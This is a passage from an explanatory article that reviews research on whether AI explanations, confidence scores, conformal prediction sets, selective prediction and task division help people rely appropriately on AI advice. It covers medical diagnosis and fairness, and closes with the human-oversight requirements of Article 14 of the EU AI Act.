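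The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, because they had to type in up to three possible diagnoses for each image. The AI was right on about four in five images. Without AI, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first 11.5 per cent of the time. The AI prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and the language-model explanation raised it by 17.7. DHInsights notes that the difference between the two was not significant. Wrong advice had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that expertise protects people from an AI's mistakes.

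A less flattering interpretation is that wrong advice could hardly have lowered the accuracy of someone who is right 11.5 per cent of the time. With the AI's help, the physicians named the right diagnosis first in about a third of cases, whereas copying the AI would have got about 80 per cent, so their main error was underreliance.

Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from task difficulty by giving the same images to 320 medical students, who were more deferential than the physicians by their measure. They classed people as deferential if all their correct answers were on images the AI also got right. This mixes deference with lack of knowledge, because a participant who ignored the AI but could not diagnose the two or three images it got wrong would also be classed as deferential.

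Even so, experts may use explanations differently from less experienced users. Xu told Columbia DBMI, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, that an expert can test an explanation against existing knowledge, while a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence. The physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with language-model explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). But earlier research cited in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* found that experts rated an AI's advice as poorer than non-experts did, yet made about as many errors when the advice was wrong.

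### Highlighted words and fairness

People have hoped that explanations would make decisions fairer as well as more accurate. If an AI treats women and men differently for no good reason, an explanation might reveal it and prompt a person to correct the decision. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this with an AI that read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Some participants saw explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job, such as "research" or "schools", while others saw explanations that highlighted words related to gender, such as "he" or "she".

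In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that people who saw the gendered words overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often because they suspected bias. Their overrides were no more accurate. The overrides tended to go against stereotypes whether or not the AI was wrong, for example by changing a woman's occupation from teacher to professor. When the highlights showed only job-related words, people's decisions leaned towards stereotypes.

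Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations are not a reliable way to make outcomes fairer. The highlights affected how suspicious people were of the system as a whole, but that suspicion does not identify which of its answers are wrong. The absence of gendered words from the highlights does not prove fairness either, because a model can pick up gender from other words that are more common in men's or women's biographies.

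### Repairing explanations or measuring what they could add

Some researchers conclude from this record that the explanations were poor, and they want better ones. They can point to *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, whose experiments with Siemens factory workers and radiologists found that heatmaps helped. The experimenters registered their hypotheses in advance, so they are less likely to have picked out chance results. The successes fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer. Haag proposes a related test of whether the form of an explanation suits the mental work the task requires. This could explain why no single type of explanation works best overall, but researchers can't predict much with it until they can say in advance which forms suit which tasks.

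Others want to change the interaction by having people commit to an answer first or, as Miller proposes, by replacing the recommendation with evidence. The skin-image study gives this view mixed support. People who saw the AI's answer before making their own judgement tended to defer to it more, and the increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among physicians with language-model explanations, but final accuracy did not depend on the order. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the researchers nonetheless suggest having users state a hypothesis and the AI then point out other conditions to consider.

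Another group, which includes Jessica Hullman, would calculate how much an explanation could help before anyone redesigns a screen. *Explanations are a Means to an End* treats an explanation as information whose value depends on the decision. Researchers first specify what the person must decide, what might turn out to be true and how good or bad each result would be. Then they calculate how well an ideal decision maker could do with people's own judgements, and how much better it could do with the explanation as well. Guo and colleagues' benchmark for reliance is based on the same kind of comparison.

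Suppose the best possible use of loan officers' own judgements would get 75 of 100 cases right. If adding a bar chart raises that best possible result to 76, redesigning the chart or training officers to use it can yield at most one more correct decision. If adding a note from the applicant's employer raises it to 85 but real officers reach only 77, the note is valuable and the officers need help using it.

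The paper applied the method to two published experiments. In one, on deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. In the other, on the sentiment of reviews, the explanations didn't help, which is unsurprising because they added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's judgements already reflected. The paper advises developers to run a pilot without explanations, find out what information people miss, and choose explanations that supply it.

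This approach implies that most explanations would tell an ideal reader nothing new, because they are calculated from the facts of the case and the AI model, both of which that reader has already fully absorbed. They can help only by drawing attention to information that real people overlook or cannot process. The approach also needs many cases with known outcomes, and it is of little use for evaluating explanations with a purpose other than the decision at hand.

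### Other ways to help people use an AI

If the aim is better decisions, explanations should be judged against simpler tools. The simplest is a confidence score, and in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, adding explanations to the score brought no measurable improvement. But a score doesn't warn users when the AI is confident and wrong, and across 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found no general benefit from showing one.

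Conformal prediction expresses an AI's uncertainty as a list of likely answers. The developer runs the AI on cases that have known answers and were not used in training, records the score it gives each correct answer, and finds the cut-off that, say, 90 per cent of those scores pass. For a new case, the system lists every answer that scores above the cut-off. If new cases resemble the old ones, the list will include the correct answer about 90 per cent of the time, and it will be short for easy cases and long for hard ones.

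In a randomised experiment, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with such lists than with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer equally often. The varying length seems to help because it shows how hard the case is. But the guarantee holds only on average, and a doctor who never looks beyond the list will miss the diagnosis in the one case in ten where it is absent.

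**Advice shown selectively.** An AI could also withhold advice that is likely to do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians treating respiratory failure. The researchers replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with a message that the model was deferring to the clinician. They used the known diagnoses to identify the wrong predictions, so no real system could choose as well.

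On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time without AI, 50 per cent when they saw the wrong prediction and 55 per cent when the system hid it. Hiding the prediction therefore recovered less than half of the loss. It also led clinicians to leave more patients who needed treatment untreated, especially clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. Some may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the AI had found nothing, although everyone in that group had confirmed that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in this condition.

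Instead of asking a person to judge each piece of advice, software can send each case to either the person or the AI, whichever is more likely to get it right. For example, an AI might have high confidence in its answers to 70 of 100 cases and get 68 of those right, but get only 15 of the other 30 right. On its own, it would get 83 right. If a person who never sees the AI's answers handles those 30 cases instead and gets 21 right, the total rises to 89.

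Fügener and colleagues (2022) found that people and an AI together could beat the AI alone when the AI decided which cases to pass to people. They could not when people decided which cases to delegate, because people judged their own ability badly. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, and the average effect was positive (0.22) but not significant. In the 2026 sequel, dividing the work was associated with better results relative to both people alone and the better partner. In the reported results, explanations were associated with better results only relative to people alone. Dividing the work still lets confident mistakes go unnoticed, and somebody has to remain responsible for cases that no person looked at.

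**Training users.** People can also learn in advance where an AI tends to fail. In the bird and review experiment, Cabrera and colleagues told some participants how accurate the AI was on particular types of case. These descriptions could help people catch the AI's failures and follow it more where it was strong. Such training works only for failures that somebody has already found and that users can recognise, and it may go out of date with each new version of the AI.

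### When deferring is the better policy

All these methods assume that the person has something to contribute to the decision. This assumption becomes less safe as AI improves. Suppose an AI is right in 980 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects 10 of its 20 mistakes. The review improves accuracy only if the reviewer overturns fewer than 10 of the 980 right answers, or about 1 in 100. Most participants in the experiments described so far overturned right answers far more often than that.

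The lay participants in the skin-image study were already in this position. They were right 69.7 per cent of the time alone and 75.8 per cent with the AI's help, but copying all its answers would have made them right 83.3 per cent of the time. The participants whom Xu and colleagues classed as deferential were less accurate alone than the others (65.8 per cent against 72.5), and deferring was sensible for them. Training them to resist the AI would protect them from its two mistakes, but it would probably lead them to make more errors than that on the other ten images.

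For someone in that position, appropriate reliance on each separate answer may be the wrong goal. It is more useful to ask what the person contributes to the decision. A doctor may know something that is not in the record, or understand what a patient is willing to endure, so the interface should make it easy to add that information. A judge may be there because a community wants a human being to be accountable for the sentence. Accuracy is then only part of the reason for having a judge, and a display that improves it slightly does not settle whether the arrangement is acceptable.

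A person may also be there to notice when the AI stops working well, but somebody who has deferred to it for years may no longer be able to tell. Schemmer, Kühl and Satzger point out in *Intelligent Decision Assistance Versus Automated Decision-Making* that the knowledge workers who lose their skills to automation are the same people who are supposed to train and challenge the AI.

### Explanations for learning, contesting and auditing

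This concern leads to a different defence of explanations, that they can keep people skilled. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca et al., 2025) argues that ordinary explanations justify the AI's answer without regard to what the user was thinking. The paper's system predicts the answer a person is likely to give and explains why the AI's answer differs. For example, someone who assumes that a salad must be low in fat could learn that the avocado in it is high in fat.

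In an experiment with 628 people, those given such contrastive explanations improved more at making decisions on their own than those given ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. A meta-analysis of assisted accuracy would show no benefit, because the gain appears only when people decide without the AI. The result does not show how long the skill lasts, or whether people who have an AI available every day will keep learning from it.

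Explanations may also serve people other than the decision-maker. An applicant who is refused a loan needs to know the reasons to contest them, and may be the only person who knows that one of the recorded facts is false. An auditor has more time than a clinician and can look at hundreds of cases together. Heatmaps did not help clinicians recognize that the pneumonia model was biased, but an auditor who saw bones highlighted in one elderly patient after another could have noticed the problem and withdrawn the model before clinicians had to catch its mistakes one at a time.

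These purposes need their own evidence. In the biography experiment, highlighted words made people suspect unfairness without helping them correct it. An explanation that leaves out the factor that mattered could similarly mislead a loan applicant. *Explanations are a Means to an End* extends its method to audits, examining how much different explanations help people identify threats in a model's behaviour.

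### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Law gives human oversight a role that does not depend on whether the pair outperforms the AI. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

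- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for signs of malfunction;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 14 mentions interpretation tools but does not require an explanation with every output. A developer might meet some of the article's requirements better with training, a record of known failures or an accurate confidence score. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which helps them contest the decision rather than helping others oversee the system.

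Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.
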